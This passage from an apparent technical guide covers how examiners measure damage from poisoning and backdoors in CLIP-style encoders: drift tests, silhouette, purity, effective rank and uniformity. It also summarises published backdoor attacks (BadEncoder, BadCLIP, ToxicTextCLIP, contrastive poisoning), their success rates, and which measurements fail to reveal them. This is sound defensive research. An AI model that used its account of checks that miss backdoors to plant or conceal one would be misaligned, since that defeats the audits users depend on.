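The target concept drifted by 0.08 more than the unrelated concepts in the suspect encoder and by 0.01 more in the control, so the excess drift is 0.07. The same calculation gives an excess of 0.04 for the target's neighbourhood.

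To test whether the target drifted more than unrelated concepts within the suspect, one can use Welch's t-test, which doesn't assume that both groups vary equally. It divides the difference in means by its standard error:

$$t = \frac{\bar d_1 - \bar d_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2/n_1 + \sigma_2^2/n_2}}.$$

With 120 prompts per group and standard deviations of 0.08 for the target and 0.02 for the unrelated concepts, the difference in means divided by its standard error is $t = 0.08/0.0075 = 10.6$. This overstates the evidence if the 120 prompts are 20 subjects in six wordings each. If all wordings of a subject drift alike, there are only 20 independent values per group, and $t$ falls to 4.3. Averaging over each subject's wordings before the test is safer. If both groups use the same subjects, a paired test on the difference for each subject is better still.

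A small p-value doesn't mean the damage is large. With 10,000 independent prompts per group and standard deviations of 0.02, a difference of 0.001 would give $t = 3.5$. Reports should therefore state the difference itself, here 0.08, with a confidence interval. Dividing by the typical standard deviation of the two groups, 0.058, gives a standardised effect of 1.4, but the raw difference is easier to compare with the benign control.

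Averages can also hide damage within the target set. If six of 120 prompts drift by 0.60 and the rest by 0.04, the mean drift is 0.068 and the median is 0.04. Reporting the 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles for every group would reveal the six outliers.

More prompts make the estimate for one encoder more precise, but they don't show how much another training run would differ. Sellam and colleagues' Multi-Bootstrap accounts for this by repeatedly sampling both the training runs and the test inputs, with replacement, and recalculating the average each time. The spread of these averages reflects both sources of uncertainty. When a clean and a poisoned run share a seed, the method samples them together, which usually narrows the interval because the two runs share part of their random variation.

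## Measuring cluster overlap and collapse

Drift shows only how far the sheep embeddings moved. Measures of overlap show whether they now lie among the aeroplane embeddings, and measures of collapse show whether embeddings have become too alike. Both use only distances within one encoder, so they need no fitted rotation. The examiner still has to compute them on the same labelled inputs in the suspect encoder, the clean reference and the benign controls.

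### Measures of overlap

#### Silhouette

The silhouette compares an embedding's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. For one sheep photograph, let $a$ be the mean distance to the other sheep photographs. The examiner also calculates the mean distance to the photographs of each other concept, and the smallest of these means is $b$. The silhouette is

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

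and lies between −1 and 1. Suppose that aeroplanes are the nearest other concept and move closer while the sheep cluster keeps its width:

| Mean distance to sheep, $a$ | Mean distance to aeroplanes, $b$ | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60 |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.20 |
| 0.20 | 0.16 | −0.04 / 0.20 = −0.20 |

At 0.60, the photograph is well inside its own cluster. At 0.20, it is almost as close to the aeroplanes as to the other sheep, and at −0.20 it is, on average, closer to the aeroplanes.

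The silhouette depends only on the ratio of the two distances, so it is identical for two encoders if all the distances in one are half those in the other. This makes silhouettes easier to compare across models than raw cosines, whose baseline differs from model to model. However, the silhouette does change with the type of distance. If 0.20 and 0.50 are cosine distances, the corresponding straight-line distances are about 0.63 and 1.00, and the silhouette falls from 0.60 to 0.37 for the same embeddings.

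#### Nearest-neighbour purity

Nearest-neighbour purity is the share of an input's $k$ nearest neighbours that have the same label as the input. A sheep photograph with eight sheep and two aeroplanes among its ten nearest neighbours has a purity of 0.8, and the average over all sheep photographs is the purity of the sheep concept. The labels of the neighbours with a different label show which concept the sheep now overlap with.

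Purity depends on how many photographs of each concept are in the test set. If there are only six photographs of sheep, each has at most five sheep neighbours, so purity at $k = 10$ can't exceed 0.5. The examiner should use the same number of photographs for every concept, and more than $k$ of each.

Two clusters can move much closer together without affecting purity, as long as they don't touch. A drop in purity is therefore a later sign of damage than a drop in silhouette.

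A single misplaced image can also lower the purity of a whole concept. If the members of a cluster lie at a mean squared distance $W$ from its centre, the mean squared distance between two random members is $2W$. An image at the centre is therefore usually closer to a member than another random member is. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, measured this effect on text embeddings split into clusters of about 100. For more than 84% of the embeddings, the centre was closer than any other stored embedding, or more than 74% with cosine distance. Real embeddings rarely lie so near a centre, but a poisoned one might. Counting how many neighbour lists each image appears in will show whether one image or a whole cluster lowered the purity.

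#### Scatter ratio

The ratio of between-cluster to within-cluster scatter compares the distances between cluster centres with the widths of the clusters. With $n_c$ embeddings in cluster $c$, $\boldsymbol\mu_c$ for the mean of that cluster (its centroid) and $\boldsymbol\mu$ for the mean of all embeddings, the ratio is

$$\frac{\sum_c n_c \lVert \boldsymbol\mu_c - \boldsymbol\mu\rVert^2}{\sum_c \sum_{\mathbf{x}\in c} \lVert \mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol\mu_c\rVert^2}.$$

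Two large clusters of equal size with the cosine distances from the silhouette example, 0.20 within each cluster and 0.50 between them, have average cosines of 0.8 and 0.5. Each centroid then has a squared length of 0.8, so the members of a cluster lie at a mean squared distance of $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$ from it. The squared distance between the centroids is $0.8 + 0.8 - 2 \times 0.5 = 0.6$, so each lies at a squared distance of 0.15 from the overall mean. The scatter ratio is 0.15/0.2 = 0.75. If the average cosine between the clusters rises to 0.75, the ratio falls to 0.125, a sixth of its former value, while the silhouette falls to a third of its former value.

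Many software packages report a scaled version, the Calinski–Harabasz index. For $K$ clusters and $N$ embeddings, it multiplies the ratio by $(N-K)/(K-1)$, so it roughly doubles when the test set doubles. Its values are comparable only between encoders tested on the same number of inputs.

Both versions sum over all clusters, so merging two of 1,000 concepts barely changes them. To test whether the sheep and aeroplane clusters have merged, the examiner should compute the ratio for those two alone.

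#### Centroid margin

The centroid margin of an input is its cosine similarity to the centroid of its own concept minus its highest cosine similarity to any other centroid. A sheep photograph with cosines of 0.85 to the sheep centroid and 0.60 to the aeroplane centroid has a margin of 0.25. If poisoning changes these to 0.78 and 0.80, the margin is −0.02 and the photograph is nearer to the aeroplane centroid than to the sheep centroid.

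When measuring a photograph's distance from the centroid of its concept, the examiner should compute the centroid without that photograph. Otherwise every photograph looks closer to its concept than it is, especially in small clusters. The centroid is also a poor summary of a concept with several distinct groups of pictures, such as "crane", whose centroid would lie between the birds and the machines.

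#### Which measure to use

| Question | Measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Have two clusters moved closer together? | Silhouette or scatter ratio for that pair | A few misplaced images |
| Do images now have neighbours from another concept? | Nearest-neighbour purity | Clusters that approach without touching |
| Is an image now nearer to another concept's centre? | Centroid margin | Damage to concepts with several distinct groups |

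If the examiner suspects that someone has paired one class with another, the best place to start is the silhouette scores for those two classes. Purity then shows whether their clusters have begun to mix. For an attack on one photograph, the examiner needs that photograph's own margin or purity.

### Four kinds of collapse

Papers use the word "collapse" for several different changes, which need different measures:

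| Change | Sign of the change | Measure that may not reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Two clusters merge | Their silhouettes and purity fall | Effective rank of the whole space |
| One cluster shrinks towards a point | Distances within it fall | Silhouette, which rises |
| All embeddings concentrate in few directions (dimensional collapse) | Effective rank falls | Purity, which can stay high |
| Every input gets nearly the same vector | The average cosine approaches 1 | Silhouette, purity and effective rank |

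A shrinking cluster can raise the silhouette even when the embeddings have become less useful. If the mean distance within the sheep cluster falls from 0.20 to 0.05 while the aeroplanes stay 0.50 away, the silhouette rises from 0.60 to 0.90. But the encoder may have stopped distinguishing one sheep photograph from another, which a search for "a black sheep in the snow" depends on. The triggered images of a backdoor also form an unusually tight cluster. The distances within clusters are therefore worth reporting alongside the silhouettes.

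Ratios can look normal even when every input gets nearly the same vector. If all embeddings move towards a common point until every distance is a hundredth of what it was, the silhouette, purity and scatter ratio don't change, because the relative distances are the same. The average cosine does change, and the centroid margins shrink towards zero. The untrained ResNet that Liang and colleagues examined was close to this state.

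#### Effective rank

Effective rank measures how many directions the embeddings really use. The examiner subtracts the mean embedding, computes the covariance matrix and divides each of its eigenvalues by their sum. The resulting shares $p_i$ show how much of the total variance lies in each main direction, and the effective rank is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

If four directions each account for a quarter of the variance, the sum is $\ln 4$ and the effective rank is 4. If the shares are 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, the first contributes 0.138 to the sum and the others contribute 0.150 each. The sum is then 0.588, and the effective rank is $e^{0.588} \approx 1.8$. The embeddings still span four dimensions, but most of their variation lies along one.

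Several other formulas have the same or a similar name. Li and colleagues call the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue the "effective rank", and the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares the "effective dimension". Some software also uses the entropy formula with singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues. All four give 4 for equal shares, but they disagree about the uneven ones:

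| Formula | Result for 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 |
|---|---|
| Entropy of the eigenvalue shares | 1.80 |
| Entropy of the singular-value shares | 3.14 |
| Squared sum divided by sum of squares | 1.37 |
| Sum divided by largest eigenvalue | 1.18 |

A fall from 3.1 to 1.8 between two papers could therefore be due entirely to the formula.

Forgetting to subtract the mean has an even larger effect. Image embeddings in OpenAI's CLIP have an average cosine of 0.47, so their mean accounts for about 47% of the total squared length. If the rest were spread evenly over 511 other directions, the effective rank would be 511 with the mean subtracted and only 54 without. An examiner could easily mistake the narrow cone of a healthy encoder for dimensional collapse. Images and texts also need separate calculations, because pooling them adds the modality gap as one dominant direction.

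The sample must also be large enough, because a hundred embeddings vary in at most 99 directions around their mean, however many dimensions the encoder has. *From Topology to Retrieval* (2025), which describes embedding spaces with a range of measures, chooses its sample size after checking how effective rank converges as the sample grows.

Effective rank measures the whole space, so it is almost useless for detecting that two concepts have merged. If 1,000 equally common concepts were each represented by a single point, and the points lay in mutually perpendicular directions, the effective rank would be 999. Moving two concepts onto the same point would reduce it to about 998. Any variation within the clusters would make the difference even harder to detect.

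#### Alignment and uniformity

Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, split the aim of contrastive training into two measurable parts. Alignment is how close the two members of a matching pair are, and uniformity is how evenly all embeddings cover the sphere of unit-length vectors. Their losses, both better when lower, are

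$$L_{\text{align}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs}}\,\lVert f(x)-f(y)\rVert^{\alpha}, \qquad L_{\text{uniform}} = \ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{independent}}\, e^{-t\lVert f(x)-f(y)\rVert^2},$$

where $\alpha$ and $t$ are positive numbers that the examiner chooses. The first average runs over matching pairs and the second over inputs drawn independently of each other.

With $t = 2$, the uniformity loss is 0 if all embeddings coincide and about −3.98 if they are evenly spread in 512 dimensions. Average cosine is a less reliable measure of spread. If half the embeddings sat at one point and half at the opposite point, the average cosine would be zero, the same as for an even spread, but the uniformity loss would be −0.69, much closer to its value for full collapse. Wang and Isola prove that only the uniform distribution minimises the uniformity loss.

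They also prove that as the number of non-matching examples per pair grows without limit, the contrastive loss separates into two terms. Perfect alignment minimises one, and a perfectly even spread, if an encoder can achieve it, minimises the other. In their experiments, encoders that scored well on both measures also did well on later tasks. Training directly on the two measures worked about as well as the contrastive loss, or better.

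The two losses help distinguish kinds of damage. He, Zha and Katabi's image noise mainly harmed alignment, because it stopped encoders from matching altered copies of clean pictures. Full collapse ruins uniformity but leaves alignment perfect. Merging two concepts barely affects either loss. In the example with 1,000 concepts, it raises the uniformity loss by only 0.0001.

Wang and Isola's theory describes pairs drawn from the same distribution, such as two crops of one photograph. An image and its caption come from different distributions, and the modality gap keeps their embeddings apart even in a sound encoder. With $\alpha = 2$, a correctly matched pair with a cosine of 0.30 contributes 1.4 to the alignment loss, so the examiner should compare the loss with the clean reference's value, not with zero.

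Uniformity needs the same comparison. An average cosine of 0.47 between images means their uniformity loss at $t = 2$ can't be below −2.12, so the image embeddings of OpenAI's CLIP are far from uniform even without poisoning. The examiner should also calculate alignment on trusted pairs, because an encoder that has learned a poisoned pair well will score well on that pair.

### How these measurements can mislead

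#### Healthy clusters can have silhouettes near zero

By common rules of thumb, a clustering is reasonable if its average silhouette exceeds 0.5 and weak if it is only a little over 0.25. High-dimensional embeddings often score far lower. On three collections of text, Li and colleagues found average silhouettes of 0.061, 0.061 and 0.063 before any attack. They used k-means, which divides data into a chosen number of groups, and chose a large number. Many of the boundaries between groups presumably cut through continuous regions, so labelled concepts in an image-text encoder could score differently.

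Concepts can be easy to tell apart even when the silhouette is low. Suppose photographs of the same concept have an average cosine of 0.50, and photographs of different concepts 0.47. With cosine distances, the silhouette is $(0.53-0.50)/0.53 = 0.057$. If the variation within each concept is spread evenly over 512 dimensions, assigning each photograph to the nearer of the two centroids is wrong for fewer than one in 10,000. The many small differences between photographs of one concept make all distances large, but they mostly cancel along the line between the two centroids.

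If poisoning raises the average cosine similarity between two concepts from 0.47 to 0.49, the silhouette drops to 0.020 and about 1.2% of photographs are closer to the wrong centroid. So a fall of less than 0.04 in the silhouette can be serious. Whether it is unusual depends on how much the silhouette varies between the benign controls.

#### Clusters of different widths

Images in a wide cluster can have negative silhouettes when a tight cluster lies nearby, even if the two clusters remain distinct. Suppose the mean cosine distance is 0.20 among sheep, 0.04 among aeroplanes and 0.16 between the two. The silhouettes are then about −0.20 for the sheep and 0.75 for the aeroplanes. Centroid margins would show that a typical sheep photograph is still closer to the centre of its own cluster, at a squared distance of 0.20, than to the centre of the aeroplanes, at 0.28. Its silhouette is negative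 because the other sheep are widely scattered.

According to *An upper bound on the silhouette evaluation metric for clustering* (2025), a desirable grouping can score below zero for this reason, or because the clusters are strongly stretched. *When Does the Silhouette Score Work?* (2025), a study of clusters in networks, reports that silhouettes also underrate valid clusters that are curved or otherwise non-convex. Neighbour purity suits these clusters better because it depends only on each point's nearest neighbours.

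#### Averages over all images

The usual average silhouette score weights every image equally, so large clusters dominate it. *Composite Silhouette* (2026) points out that this can hide poor separation in small clusters. The alternative is to average within each cluster first and then across clusters, but this can give small clusters too much influence.

For example, suppose nine concepts have 1,100 photographs each and a tenth, sheep, has 100. If the sheep silhouettes fall by 0.50, from 0.30 to −0.20, and the others don't change, the average over all 10,000 photographs falls by only 0.005, and the average over the ten concepts by only 0.05. Reporting a separate value for each concept, along with its number of photographs, makes the drop visible.

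General search scores can hide damage in the same way. After the boat-and-dog attack by Yang and colleagues, the poisoned model's Hit@10 for finding the right photograph on COCO was 0.866, slightly better than the clean model's 0.836.

#### Clusters chosen after the poisoning

Labels must come from outside the encoder. *From Topology to Retrieval* uses k-means to find between 3 and 100 clusters and keeps the number with the highest silhouette score. This is a sensible way to describe an unfamiliar space, but it could hide a merger. If the sheep and aeroplane embeddings have merged, k-means may treat them as one cluster, and that cluster may score well. *When Does the Silhouette Score Work?* reports that the score tends to favour merging clusters into fewer groups.

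*The Shape of Attraction in UMAP* (2025), a study of a popular method for plotting embeddings, computes silhouettes on known labels. Because these labels are fixed in advance, sheep embeddings that move in among the aeroplane embeddings keep their sheep label, and their silhouette scores fall.

#### Images and texts together

A silhouette score computed on pooled images and texts partly measures the modality gap. Suppose a dog photograph has a cosine similarity of 0.60 with other dog photographs, 0.47 with lorry photographs, 0.30 with dog captions and 0.20 with lorry captions. Among images alone, its silhouette score is 0.25. Adding as many captions as images to each concept lowers the score to 0.17. Widening the modality gap would lower it further, even if the images didn't move relative to one another.

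Biologists have the same difficulty when they combine different measurements of single cells. *sciCAN*, a method for combining two such measurements, calculates one silhouette score with measurement type as the label and another with cell type. A good combination scores near zero on the first and high on the second. An examiner can do the same with modality and concept, but neither score can substitute for examining images and texts separately. However, *Shortcomings of silhouette in single-cell integration benchmarking* (Rautenstrauch and Ohler, 2025) shows that silhouette-based scores can't reliably establish whether a combination has removed technical differences or preserved biological ones, because single-cell data usually violate the silhouette's assumptions.

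#### Two-dimensional plots

Plots made with t-SNE, UMAP or similar methods can show clusters that don't exist and hide real ones. In 512 dimensions, 513 points can all be equally far from one another, but in two dimensions only three can. A two-dimensional plot of 1,000 roughly equidistant concepts must therefore place some of them side by side, and a reader could wrongly conclude that those concepts have merged.

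Trustworthiness measures how many false neighbours a plot contains. For each of $n$ points, it takes the $k$ nearest neighbours on the plot and looks up their rank in the original space, where the nearest neighbour has rank 1. *Explainable Iterative Data Visualization Refinement via an LLM Agent* (2026) gives the formula as

$$T(k) = 1 - \frac{2}{nk(2n-3k-1)} \sum_i \sum_{j} (r_{ij} - k),$$

where $j$ runs over the neighbours of point $i$ on the plot that are not among its $k$ nearest in the original space, and $r_{ij}$ is the original rank. A value of 1 means there are no false neighbours.

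A high trustworthiness score doesn't guarantee that every cluster on the plot is real. *The Shape of Attraction in UMAP* describes $k = 5$ as a common choice. With that setting and 1,000 photographs, a plot could surround 20 sheep photographs with aeroplanes that ranked around 500th among their neighbours in the original space, and still score 0.99 if it were otherwise perfect. It is therefore better to compute the penalties for each concept separately. Trustworthiness also doesn't penalise a plot for separating true neighbours. Measuring that requires the same calculation with the two spaces exchanged.

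The examiner should compute silhouettes and purity on the original embeddings and use plots only as illustrations. The silhouettes in *sciCAN* come from two-dimensional UMAP plots, so they include any distortion from the projection.

#### Words in the pictures

CLIP learns to read text in images, so unrelated pictures can look like a tight cluster if they contain the same words. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this problem in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*. They wanted to find the attention heads (parallel components within each layer of a Vision Transformer) that make CLIP classify a picture of a cat as a goose when the word "Goose" is written on it.

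Their method trains an additional network to break down each head's output into features and finds the images that activate each feature most strongly. A feature's Clarity Score is the average cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of those images. Features for an object, such as a camera, tend to score high because their images look alike, while features for written text usually score low because their images share little apart from containing text. Heads with low average scores are therefore likely to be the ones that process written text.

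To test how the score could fail, the researchers added different overlays to 2,500 images and ranked the heads again. They compared each ranking with the actual effect of switching off each head individually. They also calculated the score with DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text, using the same groups of images. The table shows the rank correlations with the actual effect for a smaller and a larger CLIP model. A correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0 means no relation.

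| Overlay on the images | Smaller model, CLIP score | Smaller model, DINOv2 score | Larger model, CLIP score | Larger model, DINOv2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.611 | 0.522 | 0.280 | 0.206 |
| One repeated word | 0.479 | 0.590 | 0.135 | 0.230 |
| Words from a set of 5 | 0.166 | 0.592 | 0.000 | 0.284 |
| Words from a set of 100 | 0.329 | 0.480 | 0.190 | 0.306 |
| Scrambled letters | 0.528 | 0.700 | 0.401 | 0.313 |
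| A shape without text | 0.610 | 0.555 | 0.251 | 0.177 |

When the overlays used only five different words, the CLIP score lost most of its value in the smaller model and all of it in the larger one. The images that activated a text feature often showed the same word, so CLIP placed them close together and the feature looked as if it responded to an object. The DINOv2 score remained useful throughout. Without an overlay, however, the CLIP score was slightly better in both models, so DINOv2 isn't a better measure in general.

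Liu and colleagues tested an average cosine for ranking attention heads. They didn't test silhouettes or poisoned models. But silhouettes use the same CLIP distances, so watermarks, airline names or product labels in the test images could distort them too. Comparing a suspect encoder with a clean one on the same images removes part of this effect, but it doesn't help if the examiner used CLIP to choose or label those images. The simplest remedy is to use test images without text. DINOv2 can help check whether a group of images looks alike apart from its text, but detecting a change in the suspect encoder requires that encoder's own embeddings.

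### A backdoor that clean images do not reveal

Measures of overlap describe only the inputs tested. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) shows that testing clean inputs may reveal little about a backdoor. Its experiments use image-only models that learn to match altered copies of an image and to sort images into a fixed number of clusters.

The researchers placed triggers on 5% to 20% of the training images, using a different trigger for each class. At test time, they gave images another class's trigger. The table shows clustering accuracy for clean and triggered versions of the test images, measured as the percentage of images that fall in their class's cluster.

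| Poisoning rate | ImageNet-10, clean / triggered | ImageNet-Dogs, clean / triggered | STL-10, clean / triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.5 / 89.0 | 36.6 / 36.5 | 74.8 / 74.5 |
| 5% | 88.9 / 86.8 | 40.5 / 16.7 | 78.7 / 9.3 |
| 10% | 88.4 / 73.3 | 25.1 / 10.1 | 76.5 / 10.4 |
| 15% | 88.8 / 61.8 | 37.2 / 9.6 | 75.1 / 9.6 |
| 20% | 90.2 / 58.4 | 35.1 / 7.2 | 74.5 / 8.4 |

The first row is the control. The triggers hardly affected the model trained on clean data, so they didn't make the pictures unrecognisable on their own. After poisoned training, accuracy on clean images stayed near the baseline in most runs, but many or nearly all triggered images were in the wrong cluster.

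The exception is ImageNet-Dogs at a poisoning rate of 10%, where accuracy on clean images fell from 36.6% to 25.1%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of separating dog breeds. But their two other measures of agreement between clusters and labels fell by only about one point in the same run, so it is unclear how much damage the poisoning did. Some poisoned models did up to 3.9 points better than the clean one on clean images, which suggests that differences of a few points are ordinary variation between runs.

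Three of the accuracies for STL-10 are below 10%, although the dataset has only ten classes. This would be impossible if the researchers had rematched the clusters to the classes for the triggered images. The average accuracy over all possible matchings of ten clusters to ten classes is exactly 10%, so the best one can't be lower. They presumably kept the matching from the clean images. If so, a group of images that moved into the wrong cluster counts as entirely wrong, even if it stayed together.

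Normalised mutual information measures how well an image's cluster predicts its class, and doesn't depend on how clusters are matched to classes. It is 100 if the two correspond perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. For STL-10 at a poisoning rate of 10%, it fell from 68.5 for clean images to 43.6 for triggered ones, while accuracy fell from 76.5% to 10.4%. Some of the grouping therefore survived, although most triggered images were in the wrong clusters. It takes both kinds of measure to distinguish misassigned groups from groups that have broken up.

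The strength of the attack varied between models. At a 10% poisoning rate on ImageNet-10, three other clustering models had accuracies of 28.8%, 65.6% and 70.9% under attack, compared with about 90% for their clean versions. The main model's accuracy on triggered images was 80.5% when only one class carried triggers in training and 73.3% when all classes did.

These numbers don't carry over directly to image-text encoders. The poisoning rates are at least 500 times the 0.01% that Carlini and Terzis used for their backdoor. Zhou and colleagues also argue that sorting images into clusters during training reinforces the backdoor, and CLIP's training doesn't do this. In CLIP, the captions of the poisoned pairs determine where triggered images are embedded, so an examiner who has the trigger should measure how close those images are to the text embeddings as well as to one another.

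## Testing the effect on classification and search

Damage to the clusters matters to users when it changes what a classifier or search engine returns. But an encoder can lose most of the distance between two clusters without making any classification errors, and it can also mislabel images while its clusters stay tidy.

### Tidy clusters with wrong labels, and the reverse

Suppose that poisoning exchanges the text embeddings of dogs and lorries, so that each dog caption lies exactly where a lorry caption used to lie, and the other way round. Each dog caption takes over the silhouette of the lorry caption it replaced, so the list of silhouettes among the texts is the same as before. The silhouettes among the images don't change either, because no image has moved. For the three photographs of the worked batch, the cosines are now:

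| | Dog caption | Cat caption | Lorry caption | Zero-shot label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog photograph | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.30 | lorry |
| cat photograph | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.27 | cat |
| lorry photograph | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.18 | dog |

Zero-shot classification confuses dogs with lorries, and a search for dogs returns lorries. A linear probe stays as accurate as before because it uses only the image embeddings. The drift score does detect the exchange. If the dog and lorry captions had a cosine similarity of 0.5 before the exchange, both drift by 0.5.

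For the reverse case, give every dog photograph the value $m$ in one coordinate and every lorry photograph $-m$. Let the other 511 coordinates point in a random direction, with whatever length brings the whole vector to one. Two photographs of the same concept then have an average cosine of $m^2$, and two of different concepts have $-m^2$. With cosine distances, the silhouette is

$$\frac{(1+m^2)-(1-m^2)}{1+m^2} = \frac{2m^2}{1+m^2}.$$

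If $m$ falls from 0.7 to 0.1, the distance between the cluster centres drops from 1.4 to 0.2, and the silhouette score drops from 0.66 to 0.02. A linear classifier that uses only the sign of the one coordinate still makes no errors.

However, a probe has to learn that coordinate from labelled examples. With 1,000 labelled photographs per concept, assigning each new photograph to the nearer class mean almost never fails, even at $m = 0.1$. With only five per concept, it fails for about 24% of photographs at $m = 0.1$, but five are enough at $m = 0.7$. Overlap can therefore hurt users who have few labels even when a standard probe test shows no loss.

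### What each task depends on

| Task | Embeddings used | Condition for a correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot classification | Images and class texts | The right class text is nearer to the image than the other class texts |
| Linear probe | Images only | A flat boundary separates the classes |
| Text-to-image search | Images and query texts | The right images are nearer to the query than the rest of the collection |
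| Image-to-text search | Images and captions | The right caption is nearer to the image than the other captions |
| Image-to-image search | Images only | An image's nearest neighbours show the same concept |

The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) presents search as an extension of zero-shot classification, because both rank candidates by cosine similarity. One can still fail without the other, since zero-shot classification compares several texts for one image, while text-to-image search compares many images for one text.

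Suppose the lorry photograph in the original batch moves towards the text region, and its cosine with every caption rises by 0.15. Its highest cosine is still with the lorry caption, at 0.44, so its label doesn't change. But its cosine with the dog caption is now 0.33, higher than the dog photograph's 0.30, so the lorry photograph comes first in a search for "a dog on a beach".

Ordinary training can also change performance on one task and not another. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) describes further training of SigLIP, a relative of CLIP, on clean data with a frozen text encoder. Average zero-shot accuracy rose from 71.24% to 72.15% and retrieval improved, but average linear-probe accuracy barely changed, from 70.87% to 70.88%. The two averages share only ImageNet, so the choice of datasets may explain part of the difference.

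### The same poisoned models in several tasks

Researchers usually test a backdoor in the task they designed it for. Xiang and colleagues instead tested each backdoored model in several tasks. They reproduced five published attacks, all starting from OpenAI's weights for a CLIP model with a small Vision Transformer (ViT-B/32). They then froze each model and changed only how they used it. Most tests used CIFAR-10.

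BadEncoder, contrastive poisoning (Carlini and Terzis's method) and Liang et al.'s BadCLIP all use a trigger in the image. Bai et al.'s attack, also called BadCLIP, needs both an image trigger and a specially learned prompt. The two BadCLIP attacks are labelled by first author in the table below. ToxicTextCLIP poisons the captions in the training data.

For each combination of model and task, Xiang and colleagues first checked whether the attack was possible. The input must be able to contain the trigger, which rules out a visual patch if the user only types a query. The task must also have a possible outcome that counts as the attacker's target. If a combination failed either condition, they marked it as not applicable instead of giving it a zero. Of the 30 combinations, 15 received a value. The table omits two of the six tasks, which both need a triggered text query and didn't apply to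 any of the five attacks.

| Attack | Zero-shot classification | Classifier on frozen image features | Image-text retrieval | Reranking for a text query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 0.9998 | 0.9996 | 0.0001 | not applicable |
| BadCLIP (Liang) | 0.9994 | 0.9992 | 0.0001 | not applicable |
| Contrastive poisoning | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.0001 | not applicable |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 0.0971 | not applicable | 0.0009 | −0.025 |
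| BadCLIP (Bai) | 0.0973 | 1.0000 | 0.0010 | not applicable |

The two classification columns show the share of triggered inputs that received the attacker's label. With ten classes, chance is about 0.10. The reranking value is the change in Hit@1 when the query contains the trigger, so it can be negative.

The three attacks that need only an image trigger succeeded almost every time when a classifier used the image embeddings, but each scored 0.0001 in image-text retrieval. The same embeddings can produce both results. If a triggered dog photograph has a cosine of 0.28 with "aeroplane" and 0.22 with "dog", a zero-shot classifier labels it an aeroplane, but a search for aeroplanes ranks it below every real aeroplane photograph with a cosine of 0.30. Xiang and colleagues don't report the cosines needed to confirm this explanation.

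The figure of 0.0001 is hard to interpret because the paper describes the retrieval score only as a hit rate, a reciprocal rank or an "exposure value", and gives no value for the clean model. If the score is a hit rate over CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, 0.0001 corresponds to one image.

A second retrieval test used 200 queries about cars and a collection of 5,000 COCO images, 250 of which showed aircraft, the attacker's target. For all four attacks that use an image trigger, six measures were exactly the same in the clean and triggered conditions. These attacks have no text trigger, so the two sets of queries may have been identical, which would explain the lack of change. The result is therefore poor evidence that search is safe from these attacks.

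Other results differ from the audit's on both classification and search. In Liang and colleagues' comparison for BadCLIP++, most earlier attacks that did well against zero-shot classification had almost no effect on an ImageNet linear probe, but their own earlier attack, BadCLIP, worked in retrieval even after further fine-tuning. The classifier results probably differ partly because the audit's downstream classifier used the same ten classes as the attacks' original tests. An examiner can't assume that a backdoor in an image encoder will affect every classifier built on it, or that it won't affect search engines.

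### Swapping the encoders

Xiang and colleagues tested four of the attacks with the encoder swap described earlier. The table gives each attack's success for every combination of clean and poisoned encoders.

| Attack | Both clean | Only image encoder poisoned | Only text encoder poisoned | Both poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 0.0988 | 0.9998 | 0.0988 | 0.9998 |
| BadCLIP (Liang) | 0.0992 | 0.9993 | 0.0994 | 0.9994 |
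| Contrastive poisoning | 0.0991 | 0.9999 | 0.0994 | 1.0000 |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 0.0013 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 | 0.0009 |

Call the four values in a row $a_{00}$, $a_{10}$, $a_{01}$ and $a_{11}$. The share of the attack's effect that the image encoder produces alone is

$$\frac{a_{10}-a_{00}}{a_{11}-a_{00}},$$

and replacing $a_{10}$ by $a_{01}$ gives the share of the text encoder. A third ratio, $(a_{11}-\max(a_{10},a_{01}))/(a_{11}-a_{00})$, measures the part that needs both. For BadEncoder the image encoder's share is 1 and the other two ratios are 0. Contrastive poisoning and Liang's BadCLIP give almost the same result.

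The ratios are meaningless when there is no effect to divide. For ToxicTextCLIP, $a_{11}$ and $a_{00}$ differ by only 0.0004, and all three ratios are 0.5. Xiang and colleagues therefore require a difference of at least 0.05 before they attribute a backdoor to an encoder. The largest share must also exceed 0.70 and be at least 0.20 higher than the next largest.

For the three image-trigger attacks, the values with both encoders poisoned equal their zero-shot results, so the swap locates the backdoor only as it affects classification. It doesn't test whether some other change in the text encoder affects search.

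Bai's BadCLIP required a different test because it depends on a learned prompt. The attack succeeded every time with the prompt and trigger together, but only at chance with the trigger alone (0.0998) or the prompt alone (0.1002). These results appear to conflict with the earlier score of 1.0000 for a classifier on frozen image features, since such a classifier uses no prompt. They agree only if that classifier kept the attack's prompt, in which case the score is little evidence about reusing the image encoder alone.

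### Poisoned captions

ToxicTextCLIP poisons the captions in the training data, but Xiang and colleagues conclude that this did not make the text encoder a reliable carrier of the backdoor. To give the attack its best chance, they trained eight variants and picked the one that did best in the attack's own test, where its Hit@5 was 0.215, compared with 0.075 for the basic version. In reranking, however, putting the trigger in typed queries lowered Hit@1 by 0.050 in this variant and by 0.025 in the basic one. The trigger did not raise Hit@1 in any of the eight variants.

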